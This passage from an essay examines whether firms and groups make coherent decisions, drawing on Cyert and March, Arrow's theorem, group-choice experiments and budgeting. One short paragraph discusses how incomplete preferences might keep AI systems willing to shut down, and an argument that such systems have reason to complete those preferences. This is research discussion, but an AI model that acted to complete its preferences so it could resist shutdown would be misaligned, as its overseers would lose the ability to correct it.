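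By now the plant manager is fed up. The plant has made 2,000 fans on overtime, at an extra $20 each, and then paid its crews another $40,000 for hours it didn't need. The company agrees to hold output at 1,000 a week. This keeps stock at the level where the company loses orders, so the sales department's problem soon becomes urgent and the cycle starts again.

Over the twenty weeks the company made and sold 20,000 fans, as it would have with steady output, but it spent $80,000 more. It could instead have run overtime for five weeks, at a cost of $20,000, and then gone back to making 1,000 fans a week with 3,000 in stock. That would have satisfied all three departments. Each department's goal stayed the same throughout, and each change of policy was a reasonable answer to a real problem, but the result was worse by everyone's standards.

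An outsider could profit from this. Suppose a wholesaler buys 500 fans at $90 each when the company is desperate to reduce stock, and sells them back at $105 when it is desperate for fans. The company has the same fans and $7,500 less, so the wholesaler has money-pumped it. Manufacturers seldom buy back their own goods, but a parts supplier could do much the same by charging rush rates whenever the company speeds up production. In practice the money probably goes to several people (the supplier, the customers who get discounts, the workers on overtime), none of whom needs to know about the cycle.

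Selling at $90 and buying at $105 isn't always a mistake, though. If an unexpected heat wave arrives in between, a fan is worth more, and the company may be right to pay the higher price. A company that sold most of its fans in summer should also build up stock in spring and cut output in autumn, and its production records would look much like the desk fan company's. To tell the two apart, an outsider has to find out what the managers knew when they changed their plans. The desk fan company learned nothing new between its decisions. Those decisions moved the stock up and down, and anyone there could have predicted the week of the next complaint.

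Simulations suggest that such reactions raise a firm's costs. Cyert and March's book included a computer model of two competing firms, which *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model* calls arguably the first computational model to build in ideas about organizations. In *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model*, researchers ran it with firms that differed in one routine, such as how readily they changed their price after missing a profit goal. The more reactive firms had higher costs. The simulated industry also matched five of eight patterns that economists had found in real industries with few competitors, and partly matched two more. But the higher costs came partly from how the model represents slack and pressure, so the result can't show how much real firms lose by reacting.

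### Search, targets and slack

Cyert and March thought it was normal for firms to wait for complaints. They called this uncertainty avoidance, meaning that firms prefer to react to problems as they come up rather than forecast far ahead. Firms also make their surroundings more predictable, for example by signing long contracts or setting prices the way everyone else in the industry does.

When a result falls short of its target, managers start looking for a solution. Cyert and March called this problemistic search. Managers begin close to the symptom. If sales are down, they look first at the sales department, even if the cause is a fault at the plant. Their training and hopes also affect what they find. According to *Content and process*, senior managers may search more widely because several connected problems reach them at once.

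The targets themselves move. In Cyert and March's theory, this year's target is a weighted average of last year's target, last year's result and the results of comparable firms:

target now = a × (last target) + b × (last result) + c × (others' last result), where a + b + c = 1.

Suppose a firm sets its new target by giving a weight of 0.5 to its old target, 0.3 to its own return and 0.2 to its rivals' return. It aimed for a 10 percent return and earned 6 percent, while its rivals earned 8 percent. Its new target is 5 + 1.8 + 1.6, or 8.4 percent. A return of 8.5 percent would now count as a success, though it would have missed last year's target.

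Basing a target on past results can be sensible, because they are evidence of what the firm can achieve, and there is little point in searching for improvements that don't exist. It becomes incoherent if the target also changes how the firm values outcomes. For example, a firm earning 8.5 percent might accept a risky project when its target is 10 percent, because it needs an unusually good result to get there, but reject the same project when its target is 8.4 percent. If its finances and prospects are the same in both cases, the target alone has reversed its attitude to risk.

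Slack makes conflicting goals easier to live with. A firm has slack when it has more resources than it needs to pay for its operations and keep the members of its coalition from leaving. Slack can be spare staff, generous expense accounts or an extra warehouse. It builds up in good years, usually without anyone intending it, and in bad years the firm can cut it before cutting anything essential. If the fan company had an extra warehouse and spare cash, its finance department might not mind holding 5,000 fans, and the quarrel with the sales department would stop for a while.

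Many economists regard slack as plain inefficiency, while Cyert and March's followers point out that it reduces conflict and pays for experiments. Both may be true, and some of the studies in *Content and process* find that slack helps innovation only up to a point. Slack also lets a firm keep policies that contradict each other. A rich firm can go for years letting two plants spend very different amounts to avoid an hour of downtime, whereas managers at a firm short of money are more likely to ask why the amounts differ.

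### Predicting prices to the penny

Cyert and March also tested whether simple rules could reproduce a firm's actual decisions. They studied how a buyer in one department of a large store set prices, and wrote the rules as a computer program. For ordinary goods, the program divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. For an item that cost the store $12, this gave $20, which rounded to $19.95. Other rules covered special sales and markdowns on goods that hadn't sold.

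The program predicted 188 of 197 regular prices to the penny. It also got 56 of 58 sale prices and 140 of 159 markdowns right. Few economic models are nearly this accurate, and the program didn't estimate demand or maximize anything.

These results are strong evidence that pricing was regular, but they don't show that the prices were good. Two items that each cost the store $12 got the same price even if customers would happily have paid $30 for one of them. But a rule that looks mechanical may be close to what a seller carefully maximizing profit would do. Lazear (1984), in *Retail Pricing and Clearance Sales*, modelled a seller who doesn't know how much customers will pay for a new product and learns from what fails to sell. Such a seller does best to start with a high price and lower it the longer the product stays on the shelf, much as stores do.

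In Lazear's model, though, the best starting price and the best rate of decline depend on how many customers there are and how many of them are only window-shopping. A store that used the same markdown schedule for winter coats and plain white shirts would probably earn less than it could. The rules did give the store one kind of coherence, because any clerk who followed them would reach the same price for the same item. But they couldn't ensure that the store's prices fitted its other decisions, such as how much to order or how much floor space to give each department.

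### How real firms respond to missed targets

Later researchers tested the theory mostly by comparing a firm's performance with a target they inferred from its own past results and those of its rivals. The sociologist Henrich Greve did much of this work, and Greve (2003) used it to build a general account of how firms change in response to feedback about their performance. In his study of Japanese shipbuilders, firms spent more on research when performance fell below target, as problemistic search predicts, and also when they had more slack.

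In 2008, Greve tested sequential attention on Norwegian insurers that had goals for both profitability and size. Insurers that were smaller than they aimed to be tried harder to grow only when their profits were satisfactory. *Content and process* describes a similar result by Rowley and colleagues, who studied companies that received public governance ratings. Companies with both poor ratings and poor profits were the least likely to adopt the practices that the raters favored.

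Firms like these are more coherent than the fan company, whose priorities depend on who complained last. "First reach the profit target, then reach the size target" ranks outcomes completely and transitively, as long as the order and the targets stay fixed. A firm that follows this rule misses some worthwhile trade-offs, such as giving up a little profit for a lot of growth, but it doesn't contradict itself if those really are its priorities.

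Priorities in real firms don't seem to be so fixed. Gaba and Greve, whose study *Content and process* also covers, looked at how airlines replaced aircraft models with poor safety records. Unprofitable airlines responded to safety problems more strongly than profitable ones, whereas they should have put safety off if profit simply came first. Gaba and Greve's explanation is that managers give priority to whatever threatens the firm's survival, and an accident could put an airline that is already losing money out of business. That would be a coherent reason for the order of priorities to change, since the same accident does more damage to a weak airline than to a strong one.

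The theory doesn't predict which goal a firm will attend to next when it has more than two. Hu (2012), in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, followed fuel efficiency, safety and reliability in cars sold in the United States from 1980 to 2009. Attention depended on the circumstances and on how progress on one goal affected the others, and it didn't move between the three in any simple order. Hu concluded that the theory needs substantial changes. Managers also sometimes weigh goals openly, which sequential attention is supposed to make unnecessary. In 2010, during Toyota's safety recalls, a manager there told *Automotive News* that the company was moving engineers to safety work and might have to slow the development of new models.

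Obloj and Sengul found in 2020 that the more goals a firm pursued at once, the less likely it was to improve on any given one. This held for market share, costs and exports, but not for revenue or profit margins, which may conflict less with the other goals.

Managers can also choose which target to look at. A division may beat its own record but fall behind its rivals. *Content and process* summarizes research finding that people in this position often prefer the flattering comparison and stop looking for problems. Executives of diversified firms can point to the whole company's results when one unit does badly, or to a successful unit when the whole company does badly. A firm whose managers do this has no fixed standard, because they choose whichever one gives the answer they want.

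All these studies infer goals and attention from results. An insurer might grow in profitable years because it has more money, whatever its managers are paying attention to. The studies are good evidence that firms react to missed targets, but weaker evidence that managers attend to their goals one at a time.

### The garbage can model

The firm Cyert and March describe has targets and notices when it misses them. In 1972 Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen described organizations with even less order, where people aren't sure what they want, don't quite understand how their organization gets its results, and drift in and out of decisions. They called these "organized anarchies" and mainly had universities in mind.

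In the garbage can model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice flow through the organization more or less independently. An occasion for choice, such as a meeting, a vacancy or a budget deadline, works like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A manager who has wanted new software for years might propose it at a meeting about late deliveries. If the meeting had taken place a month earlier, while she was on vacation, the company might have hired two more drivers instead.

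Cohen, March and Olsen simulated an organization with ten participants, twenty problems and ten choices over twenty time periods. Participants supply energy, and problems use it up. In each period, participants and problems move to whichever choice open to them seems closest to completion, and a choice is made once participants have put enough energy into it. Sometimes this resolves the problems attached to the choice. But a choice can also be made before any problem has reached it, which they call oversight, or after its problems have left for another choice, which they call flight.

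They ran 324 combinations of settings, varying the workload, the distribution of energy and who had access to which choices. Organizations made most choices by oversight or flight. Resolution was the most common method only when problems couldn't easily move to other choices, or sometimes when the workload was light. Important problems were more likely to be solved than unimportant ones, but important choices were less likely than unimportant ones to solve any problems.

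An organized anarchy would be more deeply incoherent than the fan company. It might make a different choice merely because someone missed a meeting, whereas the fan company responds to real problems, though in a bad order.

In 2001 the political scientists Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts compared the verbal version of the garbage can theory with its computer code and found that they didn't match. The theory treats solutions as a separate stream, but in the code they are little more than a constant that scales how effective people's energy is. The simulated participants also tend to move together from choice to choice, because they all follow the same rule. This is far from the anarchy the theory describes, and some of the published results depend on it. Bendor and colleagues also criticized the theory for leaving out authority and strategy, although in real organizations a boss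 can tell people which problem to work on and people attend meetings for a reason. Olsen replied that they had judged the model by too narrow an idea of what a theory should do.

The criticism of the code seems to refute the simulation's specific findings. The idea that timing and attendance affect decisions doesn't depend on the simulation, and anyone who has sat on a committee will find it plausible. But it probably describes universities better than firms, since most firms have clearer goals, stronger bosses and monthly figures in which managers keep seeing neglected problems.

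### Rational members, incoherent firm

Gibbons argues that much of this would happen even if people's attention and reasoning were unlimited. He thinks the research that March began answers the question "What makes an organization seem boundedly rational, even if its members are not?" (A boundedly rational person does the best they can with limited knowledge and reasoning ability.) His answer is that the members have conflicting interests and can't write contracts that cover every decision.

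Cyert and March expected departments to slant the information they pass on, such as forecasts, and recipients to adjust for the slant. Suppose the fan company's sales director expects to sell 1,000 fans a week but tells the finance department 1,200, because shortages hurt her and surpluses don't. The finance director knows she exaggerates, so he takes off a sixth and gets back to 1,000. If an honest successor forecast 1,000, he would cut her figure to 833 and she would run out of fans, so she would learn to exaggerate too. Each director is behaving sensibly given what the other does. But if the exaggeration varies from year to year, the finance director can't remove it exactly, and the company plans production with worse information than its employees have.

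Economists have since built formal models of this kind of behaviour, often, as Gibbons says, without knowing that March had studied it first. In some of these models, rules that look like pointless bureaucracy serve a purpose. If managers know that the chief executive will respond to a good argument, they will spend their time preparing arguments. A firm may then do better to limit what the chief executive hears or how far she can respond, even though this means ignoring some useful information. For example, a rigid pricing formula might help a store avoid arguments over the price of every shirt.

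Bigger bonuses don't easily solve the problem either. A bonus for on-time delivery would give the sales director even more reason to exaggerate. Gibbons quotes the economist Bengt Holmström, who concluded after 25 years of work on incentives that strong financial ones can do a lot of harm inside firms.

The result, on this view, is the best the firm can do given its members' interests, which economists call a second-best solution. The charge of incoherence therefore applies only if a better result was available. It may not have been available if it required the firm's managers to be honest when honesty costs them money. This defence can go too far, because with enough imagination one can find a conflict of interest to excuse almost any bad policy. It works only if one can explain what stopped the firm from doing better. There is no such explanation for the fan company's production cycle,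 since a written target of 3,000 fans would suit all three departments without requiring anyone to be more honest.

Gibbons contrasts March with Herbert Simon, their colleague at Carnegie, who asked how an organization can get tolerable decisions out of people with limited knowledge and attention. Simon's question assumes that organizations can be more rational than their members, and March's that they are less so. Gibbons thinks both happen, but finds March's question more useful for understanding real organizations. The two questions also suggest different remedies. Better data and training might help a manager who misjudges demand, but not the fan company's sales director, who forecasts demand correctly but reports a different number.

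## How a group turns many views into one choice

A company's board can contradict itself even if every director reports honestly, forecasts well and has perfectly coherent preferences, because combining coherent opinions doesn't always produce a coherent result. Majority voting can fail this way with as few as three directors.

### A board that votes in a circle

A company can afford to build a plant, buy a rival or repay its debt, but only one of these. Ann ranks building first, buying second and repaying third. Bill ranks buying first, repaying second and building third. Carla ranks repaying first, building second and buying third. None of these rankings is circular, but voting on two options at a time gives the group circular preferences. Ann and Carla outvote Bill to put building above buying, Ann and Bill outvote Carla to put buying above repaying, and Bill and Carla outvote Ann to put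 repaying above building.

The board as a whole now has circular preferences, so it is open to the basic money pump that Gustafsson describes. In practice a board usually stops after two votes, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes. If the chair puts building against buying and then puts the winner against repaying debt, the company repays its debt. Whichever option the chair keeps back for the last vote will win.

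The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. If three directors ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6 percent, would produce the paradox. The share grows with more directors and more options.

A cleverer voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that for two or more people and three or more options, no rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

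- The rule works whatever rankings the members have.
- The group's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each member ranks X against Y, and not on where they put other options.
- There is no dictator, meaning a member whose preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting fails because its results aren't always transitive. Points systems avoid this problem, but they let irrelevant options affect the result. Suppose five directors each give two points to their favorite option, one to the next and none to the last. Three of them rank the plant first, the rival next and debt repayment last, while two rank the rival first, debt repayment next and the plant last. The rival wins by seven points to the plant's six. If the chair drops debt repayment, which came last with two points, the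 plant beats the rival by three votes to two. An executive who wanted the rival could therefore get it by adding a proposal that nobody ranks first.

A firm can meet all the other conditions by accepting a dictator, and many firms come close by giving the chief executive the final say. Such a firm is as coherent as its chief executive, but it loses whatever protection the other directors gave it against the chief executive's errors, such as the overconfidence that Malmendier and Tate studied.

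Firms can also avoid circles if their directors' disagreements are simple enough. Suppose the directors disagree only about how much to spend on a plant, and each likes a budget less the further it is from her favorite. Majority voting then produces no circles, and the median director's favorite beats every other amount. Boards probably have many disagreements of this kind. But if the directors also disagree about where to build the plant and how soon, circles can easily arise.

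### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Boards also vote on reasons. Suppose the three directors agree that the company should build the plant if demand is adequate and costs are under control, and not otherwise. They vote as follows:

| | Demand is adequate | Costs are under control | Build the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bill | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
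| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the board has accepted both reasons for building the plant and refused to build it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It can be expensive if the votes happen at different meetings. Before the board turns down the plant, the sales department may have hired staff because the board expected strong demand, and the engineers may have signed contracts because the board had accepted their costs.

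The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. For connected questions like these, no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it lets members hold any consistent opinions, treats them equally and applies the same rule to every question.

Under List and Pettit's remedy, the board votes only on the premises, which are whether demand is adequate and whether costs are under control, and derives the conclusion from the results. In this case it builds the plant. The board's decisions then fit its stated reasons, so a manager who reads the minutes can work out what it would want in a similar case.

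The drawback is that the board builds a plant that two of its three directors oppose. It can even build one that all three oppose. Suppose the plant also needs a permit, and Ann doubts only the demand, Bill only the costs, and Carla only the permit. Every premise passes by two votes to one, although each director thinks the plant is a mistake.

Directors also gain a reason to lie. In the table, Bill believes that demand is adequate but doesn't want the plant. If he votes "no" on demand, that premise fails and the board rejects the plant. The board then records a forecast that two of its three directors think is wrong, and other departments may rely on it.

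Voting on the premises also changes which mistakes the board makes. Suppose each director judges each of the two premises correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. If both premises are true, the board approves the plant 61 percent of the time when it votes on the premises and 49 percent when it votes directly on the plant. If only one premise is true, it wrongly approves the plant 17 percent of the time when it votes on the premises and 11 percent when it votes directly. So the more coherent procedure suits a board that worries most about missing good projects.

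### Patient and impatient owners

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, which leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. If the members of a group could measure their gains in a common unit, they could add them up and choose the option with the largest total. This rule can't produce a cycle of preferences, but Jackson and Yariv (2011) showed in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that the group's choices can still be inconsistent over time.

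Economists describe patience with a discount factor, which is the weight someone gives to a benefit a year from now relative to the same benefit today. Suppose Pat and Ivan own a company equally. Pat's annual discount factor is 0.9 and Ivan's is 0.5. Both are consistent, because they apply the same factor to every further year of delay. The company averages the weights the two owners give to each benefit. A benefit one year away gets a weight of (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70, and a benefit two years away gets (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. A delay from now to next year reduces a benefit's value by 30 percent, while a delay from next year to the year after reduces it by only about 24 percent.

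Suppose the company can sell a patent for $100,000 today or $135,000 in a year, and for simplicity that the owners value each dollar equally. Waiting is worth 0.70 × $135,000 = $94,500, so the company sells today. If the choice is instead between $100,000 in one year and $135,000 in two, the sums are worth $70,000 and $71,550 today, so the company plans to wait. But a year later, the choice is again between $100,000 now and $135,000 in a year, so the company sells. It reverses its plan even though Pat wanted to wait all along and Ivan wanted to sell all along.

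The company is more patient about distant years because Ivan hardly cares about them. Its discount factor from the tenth year to the eleventh is almost exactly Pat's 0.9.

Jackson and Yariv proved that if the members of a group differ in patience, any way of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences and isn't dictatorial must be inconsistent over time. They also showed that the director with median patience doesn't decide every majority vote over streams of payments. Unless the available streams are severely limited, voting produces cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

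Their theorem requires the group to treat delays in the same way every year. Pat and Ivan could instead write down a plan in the first year and keep using the weights they started with. They would then wait for the $135,000, as planned. But this gives Pat more influence every year. After one year her interests count 1.8 times as much as Ivan's (0.9/0.5), and after five years they count about 19 times as much. This gives Ivan a reason to reopen the agreement, so the company needs a way to hold him to it.

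Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which one person chose a stream of payments for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time. About a third seemed to maximize the others' total benefit, while the rest also cared about how equally it was shared. Each planner decided alone, so the experiments can't show how real owners bargain. They do suggest that someone trying to be fair to people who differ in patience will usually choose inconsistently over time.

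### When a market gives owners one goal

Pat and Ivan might not need to combine their preferences if they can use a capital market. Suppose both can borrow and lend at 10 percent. If the company waits a year for the $135,000, Ivan's half will be $67,500. He can borrow $61,364 against it today, which is more than the $50,000 he would get from an immediate sale. So Ivan also wants the company to wait, although he is still just as impatient.

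Under Fisher separation, which Irving Fisher set out in 1930, a company's managers can choose projects without knowing how patient its owners are. They choose the project with the highest net present value, which is the value today of its future cash flows, discounted at the market rate, minus its cost. The owners then borrow or lend to get the money when they want it. Managers can apply the same rate in every division.

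The argument also covers risk if markets are complete, which means that for every possible circumstance, people can buy or sell a claim that pays a dollar if it occurs, and everyone faces the same prices. An owner who thinks a project is too risky can then sell the risk to someone else. If the company is too small to affect those prices, all owners want it to maximize its market value.

Real markets aren't complete. If Ivan's bank charges him 40 percent, he can borrow only $48,214 against his half of the later payment, so he would rather have $50,000 now. Pat still wants to wait, so they disagree again. A family firm has no public market for its shares. Owners of a large listed company have less to argue about, because an impatient owner can sell her shares at a price that already reflects future profits.

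Risk is often harder to trade than the timing of income. Suppose one owner also works at the plant and has a house in the same town. If the plant closes, she loses her job, her investment and much of the value of her house, and no insurer will cover all of that. She may oppose a project that an owner with a broad portfolio would accept. If no traded security resembles the project, its risk has no market price that could settle their dispute.

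Owners may also want things that money can't easily buy. In a 2017 article, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that companies should maximize their shareholders' welfare rather than market value. They were responding to Milton Friedman's view that a company should make money and let its owners spend it on good causes. Friedman's advice works for charity, because owners can give away money as easily as the company can. It works less well when the company's own business does the harm. Suppose a factory makes an extra $1 million by dumping waste in a river, and cleaning it up would cost $5 million. Owners who would give up $1 million for a clean river would rather the factory stopped dumping than paid them the profit.

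Hart and Zingales suggest letting shareholders vote on such policies. This seems reasonable for a single yes-or-no question, which can't produce a circle. But if shareholders decide about pollution, wages and investment together, the company is again combining many rankings into one, and Arrow's theorem applies.

### Groups whose members have vetoes

Some groups require everyone's consent. Both parent companies of a joint venture may have to approve its budget, for example, and a lender may have the right to block large acquisitions. Such a group may not rank some options against each other, but this doesn't necessarily make it exploitable.

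John Wentworth explains why in *Why Subagents?* (2019), using the example of a committee that chooses pizza toppings. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee will add either topping to a plain pizza but won't swap one for the other, which is a gap of the kind Thornley described. Nobody can money-pump this committee, because no trade it accepts, or series of such trades, leaves any member worse off.

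Wentworth also showed that the comparison works in reverse. If there are finitely many options and no uncertainty, any preferences without circles, however many gaps they have, match those of some committee whose members all have vetoes. Two companies run by such committees, with identical directors and opportunities, may keep different strategies for years because they started with different ones. Neither company need ever have accepted a loss, though the difference looks like inconsistency to an outsider.

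Four years later, Wentworth decided that incomplete preferences were a problem after all. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell imagine choosing a pizza together. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both would trade mushroom for pepperoni. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, Wentworth vetoes the trade, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, Lorell does. They may end up with mushroom even though those two trades would have given them pepperoni, which they both prefer.

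They could avoid this by making a contract in advance. Wentworth promises not to block the trade from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell promises not to block the trade from anchovy to pepperoni. To keep it fair, they draw lots to decide whether each promise applies, and set the odds so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a group has a reason to keep making such contracts until it behaves like a single utility maximizer.

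The argument matters for Thornley's earlier proposal to keep AI systems willing to shut down by giving them incomplete preferences. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a system with such preferences has a reason to complete them.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent unexploitable if nobody can force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never passes up a sure gain. Without the contract, the pizza committee is unexploitable but not opportunistic. The paper proposes a rule for sequences of choices that would let an agent be both while keeping the gaps in its preferences, so completing the preferences may not be the only solution.

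Directors with vetoes probably can't make all the contracts that Wentworth and Lorell have in mind. The two sides must roughly agree on which offers are likely to come up, or there may be no lottery odds that both would accept. They must also keep their promises when they lose the draw. The members of Cyert and March's coalition do exchange favors of this kind, but informally, and a director who has already got what she wanted may not return the favor. A firm whose directors have vetoes can therefore be hard to exploit and still miss opportunities that everyone would have liked.

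### Groups and individuals in the laboratory

How often real groups contradict themselves has to be measured, so economists and psychologists have given people the same problems alone and in groups. They often test for the common-ratio effect. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. This reversal violates independence, because dividing every chance of winning by four shouldn't change which gamble is better.

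Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, asked pairs of people to agree on choices of this kind. The pairs were inconsistent in almost the same pattern as individuals. They also looked for signs that working in a pair had made people more consistent when they chose alone, and found none, with one exception. Bateman and Munro tested established couples, who had years of practice at deciding together. The couples' joint choices showed the common-ratio effect and the closely related pattern that Allais discovered.

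These experiments would matter less if the common-ratio effect were an artifact, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) find that it is very common in existing data, even under a stricter test they propose, based on choices between pairs of gambles. Some recent studies had suggested the effect was an artifact because they found no systematic evidence of it when they asked people to value each gamble rather than choose between gambles. Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that such valuation tests are biased if people's answers contain some randomness.

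Groups do much better on some probability problems. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave 361 students a well-known description of Linda, who is outspoken and studied philosophy, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

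Among students who worked alone without a reward for the right answer, 58 percent wrongly chose the second answer. This fell to 48 percent for students who could first talk to one other person, and 26 percent for those who could talk to two. When a right answer paid $4, the error rates were 33, 13 and 10 percent. Students answered individually even after a discussion, so the results don't show how often groups that had to agree would err. The $4 alone reduced errors nearly as much as talking to two people without a reward.

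The psychologist James Davis developed a way to analyze group decisions by looking for a rule that connects members' initial opinions to the group's choice. Suppose each of three members is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. If the group follows the majority, it is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. This lowers a 30 percent error rate to 22 percent but raises a 70 percent error rate to 78 percent. If instead any member who sees the right answer can convince the others, the group is wrong only when all three members are, which has probability p³. A 70 percent error rate then falls to 34 percent.

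In the Linda experiment without rewards, majority rule would have raised the error rate from 58 to about 62 percent in groups of three. If anyone who saw the right answer had persuaded the others, the rate would have fallen to 20 percent. The actual rate was 26 percent, much closer to the second figure. That makes sense, because the right answer is easy to recognize once someone explains it, while it is harder to prove to a colleague that she shouldn't prefer a guaranteed $3,000.

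In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) used Davis's approach to ask more generally whether groups are less biased than individuals. They found fewer than 30 studies that compared the two directly. These covered 15 kinds of bias, seven of which had only one study each. Groups increased bias somewhat more often than they reduced it, but there was no clear pattern. For example, in studies of the conjunction fallacy, the error in the Linda problem, groups made more errors than individuals when individual error rates were high and fewer when they were low, as majority rule predicts.

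Some of the biases they cover are forms of incoherence. In a preference reversal, people favor one option when asked one way and another when asked a different way. Groups were more prone than individuals to some reversals and less prone to others. The one study of sunk costs found that groups gave more weight to money already spent than individuals did. This fits Guenzel's evidence on acquisitions, although a single study is limited evidence.

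Kerr and colleagues concluded that the result depends most on how the group reaches its decision, but also on the group's size, the kind of bias and how people lean before they talk. An example shows why people's starting opinions matter. Suppose a charming presenter raises the chance that each director favors a doubtful project from 40 to 60 percent. A board of three that follows the majority would approve the project 35 percent of the time without the charm and 65 percent with it, so the vote increases the effect from 20 points to 30. If the project is obviously good, and charm raises each director's chance of favoring it from 85 to 95 percent, the board would approve it 94 percent of the time without the charm and 99 percent with it, so the vote cuts the effect from 10 points to 5. A board that votes may therefore be most easily swayed in close cases, where its judgment matters most.

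Economists tend to be more positive about groups. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviewed experiments and concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts, and less likely to be influenced by biases, limited reasoning and social concerns. The accompanying annotated list, *Suggested further reading*, describes many of the results. In the ultimatum game, one side proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Bornstein and Yaniv found that groups of three demanded about 10 percentage points more for themselves in this game than individuals did. When Luhan and colleagues let people give money to a powerless stranger, groups of three gave almost 40 percent less than individuals did.

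These results are about selfishness more than coherence. The standard predictions usually assume that players care only about their own money, but someone who likes to share can be just as coherent as someone who doesn't. Cheung and Palan provide better evidence from an experiment in which people traded an imaginary asset. Prices strayed less from the asset's true value when pairs traded than when individuals did. But in experimental auctions, Cox and Hayne found that groups of five were no better than individuals at avoiding overbidding, and in one version of the auction the winning groups overbid by more.

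Charness and Sutter list two experiments on expected utility itself, the one by Bone and colleagues and a later one by Rockenbach and colleagues. Neither found a systematic difference between groups and individuals. So the economists' more positive conclusion doesn't extend to the axioms that define coherence under risk.

### How far laboratory groups resemble firms

Engel (2010), in *The behaviour of corporate actors*, surveys this kind of research to see what we can learn from it about institutions. He defines a corporate actor as an institution to which outsiders attribute decisions without looking at the individuals who contributed. Two students who spend an hour choosing gambles hardly fit that definition, and they won't have to live with the decision for years.

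Some experiments are more relevant to firms because they vary features that firms have. *Effort and Performance* compares groups that share a reward with individuals who work alone. Group members put in less effort when they couldn't talk to one another, but groups that could talk did as well as their best member would have done alone. Kerr and colleagues, however, report that in earlier reviews groups usually beat the average individual but not their best member. In a large firm, many people share in the results but never speak to each other, so they may put in less effort even if the board members do not.

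Firms also constantly ask managers to justify their decisions. Pahlke and colleagues, whose work Charness and Sutter summarize, had people make risky choices that affected both themselves and someone else. Some knew they might have to justify their choices to the other person face to face. These people showed less loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so their choices were closer to standard theory. This is encouraging for firms, but the people in the experiment had no earlier decision to defend, unlike the chief executives in Guenzel's study.

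## How budgets and accounts tie decisions together

Managers in a firm have to fit their choices into a budget, and accountants later add up what those choices cost. These routines connect decisions that different people make in different years, whereas students who choose gambles in a laboratory can forget each choice as soon as they have made it. If firms are more coherent than their managers, budgets and accounts probably explain much of the difference.

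### One price for money

The main tool for comparing investments is net present value. For a project that costs C today and pays F₁ after one year, F₂ after two years and so on,

NPV = F₁/(1 + r) + F₂/(1 + r)² + … − C,

where r is the discount rate. The firm accepts the project if the answer is positive. Managers can also work out the project's internal rate of return, which is the value of r that makes its net present value zero. They then compare it with a hurdle rate, the minimum rate of return the firm demands before it approves an investment. For most projects the two methods lead to the same decision.

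Suppose a firm has two divisions, each with an equally risky project that costs $100. The first division's project will return $112 in a year and the second's will return $109. The first division has a hurdle rate of 15 percent, so it values its project at 112/1.15, or $97.39, and turns it down. The second has a hurdle rate of 8 percent, so it values its project at 109/1.08, or $100.93, and goes ahead. The firm has spent $100 to get $109 when it could have got $112, so it has given up $3.

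If both divisions use the same rate, the firm never takes the worse project and leaves the better one. At 8 percent it accepts both projects, at 10 percent only the better one, and at 15 percent neither. The rate may still be too high or too low. In effect, every division pays the same price for money, whereas the two plants paid different prices to avoid an hour of downtime. If the firm has a fixed amount to invest, headquarters can raise the rate until the projects that pass use up exactly that amount. The last dollar then earns about the same in every division.

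A fixed discount rate also keeps plans stable over time, because a year's delay reduces a payment's value by the same proportion whenever the delay begins. Pat and Ivan's company planned to hold its patent for a larger payment and then sold it early. At any fixed rate below 35 percent, it would have held the patent, and at any higher rate, it would never have planned to hold it. Owners who can borrow and lend freely also have a reason to agree on the market rate.

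An outsider can profit from a firm that uses two discount rates. Suppose the first division owns a claim to $112 in a year. At 15 percent, it values the claim at $97.39, so it sells the claim to a dealer for $98. The second division, at 8 percent, values the same claim at $103.70 and buys it from the dealer for $103. Both managers think they got a good deal, but the firm still owns the same claim and has $5 less.

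Even a firm with a single discount rate can contradict itself if it switches between methods of ranking projects. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, note that net present value and the internal rate of return can disagree when a firm can choose only one of several projects. For example, suppose one project turns $100 into $150 in a year and another turns $1,000 into $1,300. The first has the higher internal rate of return, at 50 percent compared with 30 percent. But at a discount rate of 10 percent, the second has the higher net present value, at about $182 compared with about $36. A committee that switched from one method to the other would reverse its choice between these projects even if it had no new information.

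### The rates firms actually use

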